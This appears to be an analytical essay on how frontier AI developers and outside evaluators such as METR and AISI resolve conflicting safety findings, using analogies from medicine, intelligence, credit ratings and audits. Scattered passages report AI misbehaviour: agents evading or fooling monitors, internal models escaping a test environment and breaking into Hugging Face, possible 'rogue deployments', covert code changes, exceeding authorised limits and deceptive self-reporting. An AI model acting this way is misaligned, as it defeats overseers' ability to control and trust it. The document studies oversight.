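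Testing an AI model without its safeguards is like testing pure glyphosate, and testing the released product is like testing the weedkiller sold in shops. If one evaluator tests the bare model for dangerous knowledge and another tests the product's refusals, they should each write down their question before they compare answers. The glyphosate case also shows that testing different things may explain only part of a disagreement, even when that explanation is convenient for both sides. Evaluators can check this by each running at least one test on the same version.

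The companies' unpublished studies made it harder for outsiders to judge who was right. EU law now requires EFSA to publish the studies that support an application, apart from confidential details. Readers face the same difficulty when an AI evaluator relies on a developer's unpublished results.

### Medicines: consulting early and deciding separately

The FDA and the EMA often assess the same new medicine, and neither is bound by the other's decision. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications 2014–2016* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2020) covers the two agencies' decisions on 107 applications. The agencies agreed on whether to approve the medicine in 91% of cases at first, and in 98% after companies had resubmitted applications or asked for re-examination.

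Chance agreement inflates those figures, as it does in AI safety tests. Companies seldom apply to both agencies with a medicine they expect to fail, so most applications succeed. If each agency approved 95% of applications at random, the two would still agree about 90% of the time. The causes of disagreement are more useful to know than the rate. The most common cause was that the agencies drew different conclusions about whether a medicine worked, and the second most common was that they had received different clinical data. Companies often applied to the EMA later, with extra trials or longer follow-up of the same patients. The EMA was then more likely to give a standard approval or allow wider use.

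The agencies talk before conflicts arise. Their specialists hold regular calls on subjects such as cancer drugs and medicines for children, under agreements that let them share confidential information. Before beginning its main trials, a company can also ask for parallel scientific advice by sending both agencies the same questions, such as which patients to include and what counts as success. The agencies discuss the plan with each other and with the company, and then each gives its own advice. They may still disagree, but the company learns this early enough to design a trial that satisfies both.

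Agreeing on a test beforehand may be the easiest practice for AI evaluators to adopt, because it takes much less work than explaining a conflict afterwards. Two institutes could settle the token limit, the number of attempts and the scoring rule in a single meeting, then run their tests and reach their verdicts separately. They should also keep some of their tasks and graders separate, so that their tests don't share every flaw.

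Companies have good reason to give medicines regulators data and answer their questions, because a medicine can't go on sale without approval. An AI developer can usually release its model even if it doesn't cooperate with an evaluator. Medicines regulators also have more time than AI evaluators, since a standard review takes most of a year, and the medicine's formula normally stays the same throughout. AI evaluators may see different versions of a model, much as the EMA sometimes saw later data than the FDA.

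### Intelligence: confidence and recorded dissent

American intelligence analysts separate two kinds of uncertainty, likelihood and confidence. Likelihood describes the event, such as a 55% to 80% chance that a country will test a missile. Confidence describes the basis for the judgment, including how good the sources are and how much analysts have to assume. Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis, tells analysts not to put both in the same sentence because readers easily confuse them.

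AI evaluators could likewise state how likely a conclusion is separately from how confident they are in that judgment. "The model is probably below the threshold" might be based on months of expert testing or on three days of prompting. If an evaluator adds "we have low confidence, because we had three days and could not see the model's reasoning", a decision-maker has a reason to ask for more testing that the probability alone would not provide.

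Several agencies contribute to a National Intelligence Estimate, and an agency that disagrees can have its own view printed in the document. The best-known example is the October 2002 estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*. Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research considered the evidence inadequate for that judgment.

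Much of the argument was about aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. Most agencies thought they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the Department of Energy thought the tubes were poorly suited to this. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with them and considered artillery rockets a more likely use. The Department of Energy still agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, but for other reasons. A count of votes on that conclusion would have hidden that the government's own centrifuge experts rejected a main piece of evidence for it.

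That same month the Central Intelligence Agency published an unclassified paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, which kept the main conclusion about nuclear weapons but left out the bureau's objection. It mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, without identifying those specialists. It also dropped phrases such as "we judge", so opinions read like facts. The Senate Intelligence Committee criticised these changes in 2004, after the invasion of Iraq. By then American investigators had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme, and they later concluded that Iraq had ended its programme in 1991.

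In AI testing too, a dissent can disappear when someone else summarizes it. A system card reporting only that "external evaluators raised some concerns" would leave out who objected, how expert they were and which finding they disputed. Each evaluator could instead write a short statement for the developer to print unedited next to the developer's own conclusion. This would take little time. The agencies produced the whole Iraq estimate in about three weeks, roughly as long as some outside evaluators get with a new model.

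Intelligence is closer to AI testing than food or medicine is in one respect, because the subject may respond to being observed. A government may hide what it is doing and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas a chemical such as bisphenol A does not change its behaviour. But the agencies did not need Iraq's permission to collect evidence, and Iraq had no say over the text of their assessments. AI evaluators often need the developer to approve both their access to evidence and the text of their report.

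Recording dissent also doesn't reveal mistakes that everyone makes. The State Department's bureau was right to doubt the nuclear evidence, but it did not object to the estimate's conclusion that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and investigators found no stockpiles of either. A reader who assumed that undisputed conclusions had strong evidence would have trusted that conclusion more than the nuclear one.

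## How frontier AI developers and evaluators handle disagreement

AI developers and their evaluators have no equivalent of Article 30, which requires European food scientists to explain their disagreements. They mostly handle conflicts through voluntary exercises, on terms they negotiate each time. Some of these exercises have exposed errors, though often after the model was in public use.

### Reviewing a developer's argument

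Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that Anthropic's deployed models posed a very low, but not fully negligible, risk of sabotage. They published two reviews alongside the report, one by other Anthropic staff and one by METR. Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts with METR for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

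METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's risk reports. In this kind of review, the developer builds the argument and the evaluator looks for weak steps. In March 2026, for example, METR (2026) disagreed with Anthropic mainly about how reliably Anthropic's alignment assessment would detect a misaligned model. Such reviews are good at catching overstatement but poor at finding dangers the developer never considered.

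The most concrete dispute so far is in METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. In February 2026 Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for its models, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed it could.

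Five of the 16 participants had at first given less reassuring answers. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR learned from correspondence with Anthropic that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and objected that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a "no". According to METR, the accurate result was that 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not directly answer.

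METR objected to something in Anthropic's report but expected Anthropic to correct it, so METR wrote a second version of its review without the objection. METR (2026) published both versions in May and recommended the original, which covers the report as METR received it. Neither version confirms that Anthropic made the correction. METR had also reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report in March.

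Correcting one answer would not fix the survey's larger problems. The most reassuring option on the form was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 30%, which is not very low, they would all have ticked that box and the survey would have looked unanimous. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people give any percentage. It also thought that the survey's wording might lead staff to understate the model's abilities, and that following up only the more worrying answers could have the same effect.

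METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had tried to rule out full automation of AI research, but METR pointed out that partial automation might be enough to be dangerous. If AI systems ran and analysed every experiment while people only chose the overall direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. It based this judgment on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on the model's months in public use without credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone.

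METR's severity labels are easy to misread. It called none of the problems in Anthropic's argument "critical", but it reserves that word for problems serious enough to make it reject the developer's conclusion. Because outside evidence had already persuaded METR to accept the conclusion, even a large gap in the argument could count as only "significant". METR said that without that evidence, it might have called some of the problems critical.

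The review took nine weeks. METR began on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and published on 8 May. A review this long is too slow for most release decisions, but it can improve the next risk report.

### More access and less public evidence

The next dispute was about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding it up significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of Anthropic's report was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two"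 would have been more informative than "less than two".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR and Anthropic had much of the same data but interpreted it differently. With any realistic margin of error, an estimate of 1.97 can't show whether the true figure is above or below two, so it would have been fairest to say that nobody knew.

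METR could challenge Anthropic's wording because it had seen the private figures, but this access came with limits on what it could publish. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

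Two weeks earlier, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had been based only on Anthropic's unredacted internal report. METR (2026) worked under different terms again when it summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 for the system card.

| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | Anthropic's control over the text | What happened |
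|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the February report on automated research | The report, some internal documents and answers to questions | Could redact or veto | No redactions |
| Review of the August report on misalignment | The internal report | Could redact or veto | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
| Assessment of research acceleration | Extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |
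| Summary for the Mythos 5.2 system card | The model itself, through remote access, and some company information | Could edit METR's draft | METR approved the final text |

Redaction seems the least harmful of these powers, if the evaluator can say what is missing and whether it mattered. A veto can hide a disagreement completely, and an edited summary leaves readers unsure whose words they are reading. METR says it wants to move away from vetoes.

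Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to oversee the company, can request an outside review of a risk report but did not do so in August, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5 review the August report, which assessed the model's own risks, and gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The model raised at least one criticism that thezvi shares, which is that Anthropic may have too easily dismissed the possibility that its training had made its alignment tests less trustworthy.

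### One evaluator and four developers

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI the same questions. METR (2025) had announced the previous November that it wanted to assess each company as a whole, where earlier work had focused on single models, and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry.

The four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how staff used them. METR asked what harmful actions the companies' AI agents could take, whether the agents would attempt them, and whether the attempts could succeed despite monitoring. To answer the first question, METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack its own infrastructure, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). For the second, it relied mostly on real incidents, including some the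 companies reported privately, and put little weight on staged demonstrations of misalignment.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

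Because METR asked the same questions about all four companies, any difference in how dangerous their agents look can't be due to evaluators using different methods. But METR's main conclusions describe the four companies together, so they don't settle a disagreement about any one of them. All four assessments also share METR's blind spots. To find out how much that matters, a second evaluator would have to ask the same questions using its own tests.

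The evidence from each company was also uneven. Anthropic was the only one where a METR researcher spent three weeks inside the company attacking the software that monitors its agents. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attack almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes. Current models do their hard reasoning in text that monitors can read, so METR thinks these models would find the same attack very difficult.

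*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first case in which an outside evaluator had employee-like access to a frontier developer's internal systems. In the second case, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI after its internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. On-site access did not guarantee enough evidence to resolve a dispute about what had happened.

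More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter calling on each frontier developer to host several evaluators. The signatories also want evaluators to be free to report how their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's staff. Of the letter's conditions, this one would do the most to make disagreements visible if developers agreed to it.

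### Rivals and internal teams

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published their findings that August. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse. In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes. A company that worries most about false answers could draw the opposite conclusion from these results to one that worries most about unhelpful refusals.

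A rival company can test a model rigorously and has little reason to go easy on it. But because it competes for the same customers, readers may doubt its criticism even when it is right. Two companies that test each other may also both prefer to be polite. The two companies do not appear to have published a second exchange. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, who include staff from Anthropic and Britain's AISI, have since reported frontier models covertly changing code and helping users commit fraud in simulations. That was a joint study, and nobody tested Anthropic's models in return.

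Sometimes the developer's own staff are the stricter evaluators. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two internal evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within its authorised limits, and the other tested whether it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI had been expected to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, the following month.

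For GPT-6 Astra and similar models, OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation that could block even internal use. A company's own safety team can stop a release quickly if its managers listen, while outside evaluators can usually only advise.

The public has only OpenAI's account of why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. No outside evaluator appears to have published findings on the model, and METR does not list a report on it. Outside evaluators may have agreed with OpenAI, disagreed, or never tested the model. Their findings often appear in a model's system card, so if a developer cancels a release, readers may never see them. As a result, published disagreements are mostly about models that the developer decided to release.

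### What developers do with adverse findings

Publishing an adverse finding doesn't ensure that the developer acts on it. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence of what happened after such findings were published. They collected 449 reports from March 2023 to August 2026 by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models.

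The team classed 211 of these findings as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and describe something that might be a credible hazard under developers' own safety frameworks. Companies gave no specific and proportionate public response to 154 (86%) of the 179 findings that also met the team's criteria for significant risk.

A company counted as responding to a finding only if it publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Under this strict definition, only 25 of the 179 findings drew a response. Casper and colleagues also looked for effects on public policy and found them for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, only one of which involved binding action.

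Developers did not necessarily ignore the 86% of serious findings. A company might fix a weakness without crediting the evaluator, or keep the fix quiet to avoid alerting attackers. It might also publish a good argument that the evaluator was mistaken, which is a response but not a mitigation. Even when a company is open about its fixes, it is hard to tell whether an evaluator's report prompted them. For example, Anthropic's staff had seen much the same behaviour in the early version of Claude Opus 4 as Apollo had, so Anthropic might have changed its training without Apollo's report.

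Developers may have acted on anywhere from about 14% to nearly all of the 179 findings. If they quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings that have no documented response, the total would be 102, or 57%. Casper and colleagues conclude only that there is limited public evidence of consistent responses. Even a documented response doesn't prove that the problem was fixed, since a new safeguard may not work.

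The figures do show that outsiders usually can't tell what a developer did about a serious finding. Charnock and colleagues, who include Casper, propose that each developer make a senior employee accountable for responding to embedded evaluators. The developer would publish which recommendations it will adopt and report its progress, and serious unresolved concerns would go to its board or another oversight body.

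*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) goes further. It proposes that a company document its corrective action and the reasons for it, and that the outside verifier then test again, also checking that the fix has not caused new problems. Under such a rule, Apollo would have rerun its tests on the final version of Claude Opus 4.

### A procedure for two conflicting reports

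Suppose an auditor reports that an attack on the hypothetical model Heron succeeds in 20% of attempts. The developer replies that it has since strengthened the safeguards and that the same attack now succeeds in 2% of attempts. The two could work through five steps, some of which AI evaluators have already tried.

1. **Match the versions and test conditions (tried).** Each side writes down what it tested and how. That should include the software around the model, which OpenAI calls the harness, because it can change how a model uses tools and recovers from mistakes. Government institutes did much of this in their joint tests. For Heron, this step might show that both rates are right, but for different versions.

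2. **Exchange transcripts (tried, but not routinely).** Each side reads the other's successes and failures. AISI and Anthropic both worked from transcripts of the Mythos 5 incident. In the dispute over Anthropic's staff survey, METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations. It had no reason to suspect strong pressure on staff, but it could not check for itself.

3. **Replicate the disputed result (partly tried).** Someone other than the auditor repeats the attack on the checkpoint that the auditor used. Researchers have repeated developers' tests on released models, as they did with Meta's cybersecurity tests. Independent replications of a contested finding on an unreleased checkpoint seem to be very rare, at least in public.

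4. **Agree on a deciding test in advance (apparently untried in a public dispute).** The two sides choose a test whose result they expect to differ, and say beforehand what each result would mean. For Heron, they could make 50 new attempts on the version meant for release and agree that five or more successes would support the auditor. If the attack still works 20% of the time, this test would wrongly favour the developer about 2% of the time. If the true rate is 2%, it would wrongly favour the auditor about 0.3% of the time. A true rate of 10% could easily go either way, so they should also agree to publish the number of successes. Government institutes have agreed on prompts before a joint exercise, but that was not a test to settle an existing dispute.

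5. **Publish what remains unresolved (partly tried).** A one-page joint statement, on the model of Article 30, would be enough. METR's reviews already set out its disagreements with Anthropic in detail, but METR writes them alone. If the developer and the auditor agree that Heron's attack works 10% of the time but not on whether that is acceptable, more testing won't help, and the page should make clear that they now disagree about how much risk to tolerate.

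## Whether developers can choose a favourable evaluator

A developer controls access to its unreleased models, and sometimes what evaluators may publish, so it could avoid conflicting verdicts by making sure the less favourable report never appears. Evaluator shopping means choosing or replacing evaluators, or withholding their reports, to get a favourable verdict. Researchers have studied similar behaviour in credit ratings and company audits for decades. There is much less evidence from AI, and the main public case is a dispute in autumn 2026 over what Britain's AISI could test.

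### Four practices

A developer can choose who tests its model. If it knows from experience that one evaluator clears half of all unsafe models and another clears 5%, it can invite the lenient one and so have no bad report to hide.

A developer can also narrow what an evaluator may test. Suppose a danger is equally likely to lie in any of four areas, and an evaluator catches 80% of the dangers in the areas it examines. If the developer opens only three of the areas, the evaluator catches 60% of all dangers, though everything in its report may be true. Short deadlines and active filters can have the same effect.

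Outsiders can more easily notice when a developer replaces an evaluator after a bad report, because they can compare the dates of the two events. Withholding a report is the hardest to notice, and readers can't account for a report they don't know about. Anthropic, for example, could have vetoed some of METR's reviews in 2026.

All four practices count as shopping only if the developer uses them to get a better verdict. A developer may instead have an innocent reason, such as wanting a specialist, having little time before a launch, or needing to protect trade secrets.

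### What a choice is worth

Suppose each evaluator independently clears an unsafe model 20% of the time. A developer that may try n evaluators and show the public one clearance succeeds with probability 1 − 0.8^n. If each evaluator also clears 90% of safe models, and 5% of models are unsafe to begin with, the clearance becomes less informative as n grows:

| Evaluators the developer may try | Chance that an unsafe model gets a clearance | Chance that a cleared model is unsafe |
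|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 49% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 67% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 89% | 4.5% |

When a developer can choose among ten evaluators, the public learns almost nothing from a clearance, because the risk remains close to its pre-test level of 5%. Readers can allow for this if they know how many evaluators the developer tried, but anyone who sees one clearance and assumes there was only one test will be too confident.

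Three evaluators also miss 49% of unsafe models when it takes all three to block a release. A developer that can hide bad verdicts puts that rule into effect, even if the regulator thinks it is using a different one.

A developer gains less from shopping among evaluators who make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, where every evaluator misses the same 10% of dangers, the chance that at least one clears a dangerous model is 37% with three evaluators and 50% with five. If all evaluators always agreed, the chance would be 20% however many there were.

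### Why complexity encourages shopping

Issuers of bonds and other securities have paid for their own credit ratings since the 1970s, but ratings became seriously inflated only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp proposed that issuers started shopping for favourable ratings so late because securities had become more complex.

Their argument works even if every agency is honest and its forecasts are right on average. Agencies will nearly agree about a simple bond, so an issuer gains little by picking the highest of several ratings. They will disagree more about a complicated bundle of mortgages, so the highest rating will be further above the truth.

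The same thing can happen with safety scores. Suppose the hypothetical model Heron has a true risk score of 50, and its developer needs a score of 45 or less. Each evaluator's score is right on average but varies around 50, with a standard deviation of 2 points if the model is easy to assess and 10 if it is hard:

| Evaluators tried | Chance of a passing score, easy to assess | Chance of a passing score, hard to assess |
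|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 31% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 67% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 84% |

The hard-to-assess model would pass only 19% of the time if its developer had to publish the average of three scores. Extra evaluators therefore make the public verdict more accurate if the developer must publish every score, but less accurate if it can choose just one.

Frontier models are probably closer to the second column. METR scored the same runs of GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways and got time horizons from 11 to more than 270 hours.

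### Trusting buyers and raters who depend on issuers

Raters may also have a reason to be lenient. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Only a bad one can default, and it does so with probability p. A rating agency gets a private signal that is right with probability e. The issuer sees the proposed rating and pays only if it wants the agency to publish it.

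An agency that gets a bad signal can report it honestly and probably earn nothing, or publish a good rating and collect the fee. The investment is then bad with probability e, so the agency's expected loss of reputation is e × p × R, where R is the damage it suffers if a highly rated investment defaults. It gains by inflating the rating if

fee > e × p × R

If e is 0.8 and p is 0.3, inflation is profitable when the fee exceeds 24% of R. In a boom, when defaults are rarer, p might be 0.1, and a fee of just over 8% of R would be enough.

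The fee a rating agency can charge depends on how much investors trust its ratings. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives, so they discount its rating and can treat a missing one as a bad sign. Trusting investors believe the rating, so an issuer with a good one can charge them more, and the agency can ask for a share of the extra money. Bolton and colleagues suggest that pension fund managers may be trusting because their pay depends little on how the investments perform.

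In this model, two agencies can serve investors worse than one. Two ratings contain more information, but the issuer can choose to publish only the better one. With e at 0.8, one honest agency gives a bad investment a good rating 20% of the time, and at least one of two such agencies does so 36% of the time. Bolton and colleagues found that a single agency was more efficient under a broad range of assumptions, and under all of them in a two-period version where reputation depended on the agency's conduct. They also cite evidence that the quality of corporate bond ratings declined as a third agency, Fitch, became a stronger competitor.

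AI evaluation differs in some ways. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, so the closest thing to a fee is access to the next model. The formula also leaves out other reasons that people at a safety nonprofit have to report a danger. But p is small for catastrophic risks, so an evaluator that wrongly clears a model will probably never face the consequences. And many people who read that "external experts" tested a model are like the trusting investors, because they don't know who else could have tested it.

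### Lennox's study of company audits

Auditors check a company's accounts and publish an opinion on them. An unfavourable opinion, such as a warning that the company may not survive, can lower its share price and make it harder for the company to borrow. Managers therefore have a reason to dismiss an auditor who is about to give one.

Early American studies compared the old auditor's last opinion with the new auditor's first. The new opinions were generally no better, so the researchers concluded that opinion-shopping did not work. *Do companies successfully engage in opinion-shopping?* (Lennox, 2000) makes a different comparison, using British data.

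In an invented example, 100 struggling companies change auditors, and the new auditors give 55 of them unfavourable opinions. The old auditors would have given 70 this year because the companies' finances have got worse, so changing auditors spared 15 companies an unfavourable opinion. The old comparison misses this effect because it compares the 55 with the 50 unfavourable opinions that the old auditors gave last year, when the companies' finances were better.

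Nobody can observe the 70, so Lennox estimated it. Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, sets out the method in full and applies it to American companies:

1. Fit a statistical model that predicts whether a company gets an unfavourable opinion. It uses last year's opinion, measures such as profit, debt and size, and whether the company changed auditors. It also lets new and retained auditors respond differently to the same facts.
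2. Use the model to give every company two probabilities of an unfavourable opinion, one if it keeps its auditor and one if it changes. One of these always describes something the company did not do.
3. Subtract the second from the first. A positive difference means that changing would help.
4. Test whether companies with a larger difference are more likely to dismiss their auditor, after allowing for other reasons to do so.

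In Britain, the difference was a highly significant predictor of auditor changes. Companies can also shop by keeping a lenient auditor. Lennox found that leaving out companies that kept their auditors, as the early studies had done, would have led to the wrong conclusion that British companies did not shop.

The American data covered 18,445 decisions to keep an auditor and 828 dismissals between 1996 and 1998. Lennox estimated that shopping motivated 17% of the dismissals, or about 140. These dismissals tended to come later in the reporting period, perhaps because companies waited until they could guess the opinion, or wanted to give the new auditor less time to find problems. Companies shopped even though American rules required them to disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreements.

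The method's main weakness is that the opinion a company avoided is always an estimate. If companies that change auditors differ in ways their accounts don't show, the estimate could be wrong in either direction. The method also finds a pattern across many companies and can't prove that any particular one was shopping for a favourable opinion.

Later studies suggest that the pattern is common but not universal. Garcia Osma, Gill-de-Albornoz Noguer and colleagues (2022), in *Opinion-shopping*, applied Lennox's method to Spanish companies and found that the companies shopped successfully by changing audit firms, but not by changing the partner in charge within a firm. Compliance Week reported a study of more than 11,000 distressed American companies from 2004 to 2012, which found that companies could still shop for opinions after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act tightened the rules on auditors' independence.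 The Trusted Professional's *Study* links more competition between audit firms to more shopping.

### The dispute over AISI's access

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI, so the institute had no chance to influence the safeguards before launch. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times reported that this was the first time a major model had launched without going to the institute first, and that Anthropic had given comparable American organisations access. eWeek noted that a year earlier Anthropic had said government testers received its systems at several stages of development and that their findings led to changes in its defences.

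Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that British officials feared a wider protectionist trend among American developers. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) also described concern in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. But the Cabinet Office did not criticise Anthropic and pointed out that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

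Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the United States had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

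On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request. Reuters repeated the report but had not yet received a reply from the White House or either company (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, Straits Times, 2026). Less than two weeks later, AISI published test results for Mythos 5.1, so it had gained access to that model by then.

AISI was only one of several outside evaluators in this period:

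| Model | Outside testing on the public record |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | AISI in July, and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, from September |
| Mythos 5.1, released 1 September | METR and other partners before release, and AISI by 23 October |
| GPT-6 Astra, released in early September | AISI before release |
| Opus 5.5, released 22 September | METR, in partnership with Anthropic |

METR dates its evaluation of Opus 5.5 to 22 September, launch day. Anthropic ran most of the tests of Mythos 5.1 itself. It writes in the system card that METR's findings were consistent with its own view that the risk from automated AI research was low. Another partner saw the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic disclosed this and rated its severity as low.

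The White House's reasons come from one unnamed senior official, who told Politico that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official also said that the developers were American companies and that reviewing first was "our policy with every new frontier model". This second reason would apply even to a model that posed no security risk.

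Anthropic has not publicly explained why AISI could not test Mythos 5.1 before launch. When it released the model, Anthropic said that only a set of American organisations could use it, and that it was working with the US government to include international partners as soon as possible.

### Shopping, security or government instruction

The request is enough to explain what happened to the models launched on 22 September, since it covered two rival companies and came from a government with power over both. Either company might have welcomed an excuse to avoid a bad verdict, but we don't need to assume that either was trying to avoid one.

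The decision on Mythos 5.1 is harder to explain, because it came more than three weeks before anyone reported a request. The timing looks bad for Anthropic. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI tested Mythos 5 from 25 to 28 July. In August, AISI disclosed that the model had attacked a real software project, and it then did not test the next Mythos model.

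That sequence is weaker evidence than it seems, because if an evaluator often publishes unfavourable findings, almost any loss of access will come soon after one of them, whatever the cause. The Next Web describes AISI as one of the most direct critics of how frontier agents behave.

Mythos 5 had also been available only to selected American organisations, yet AISI could test it in July. Limits on foreign customers therefore can't by themselves explain why AISI was left out of testing Mythos 5.1 in September, and eWeek asks why that model was different.

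American policy may have changed in between, since the US government was already closely involved in deciding who could use these models. In June it imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that cut off foreign users. In July the administration was deciding which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). If the unnamed official was right that American review came first for every new frontier model, the policy would have covered Mythos 5.1 too. AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra seems to contradict the official's claim, unless American agencies had already finished reviewing that model.

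ENISA's experience also suggests that nationality affected access. The European agency began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but did not get Mythos 5.1. It had not recently published a damaging report on Anthropic, so punishment for criticism would not explain its exclusion. METR, which is American, did get access, although it had publicly challenged Anthropic's staff survey and its claims about faster research. But METR mainly assesses autonomy and AI research, so Anthropic could have given it access and still avoided another bad result in cybersecurity.

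Security could also have been a genuine concern. Anthropic considers Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which share the same weights, its strongest models for cyber work up to that time, and a government might reasonably want to fix its own systems before more people can use such a model. Containment was also a concern, because AISI's July test had reached real people outside the exercise. After that incident, Anthropic paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls. A pause might explain why AISI could not run another hacking test, but not why it could not test the model for anything else.

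Anthropic also released its own review of four similar incidents in September, and in the Mythos 5.1 card it raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment. A company trying to hide its models' misconduct would probably not have done this, although disclosing old incidents is different from inviting someone to find new ones.

Government policy is therefore the more likely explanation for Mythos 5.1, but this has not been established. Anthropic could settle much of the question by saying whether and when officials asked it to withhold the model.

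The reason an evaluator is missing affects how readers should treat the remaining evidence. Suppose three independent evaluators each catch 80% of unsafe models. If one drops out for reasons unrelated to its verdict, the other two will both clear an unsafe model 4% of the time. If the developer can remove the least favourable report, that rises to 10.4%. A government's order may be closer to the first case, but the public still loses an evaluator. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart and called the Mythos 5.1 decision a "worrying precedent".

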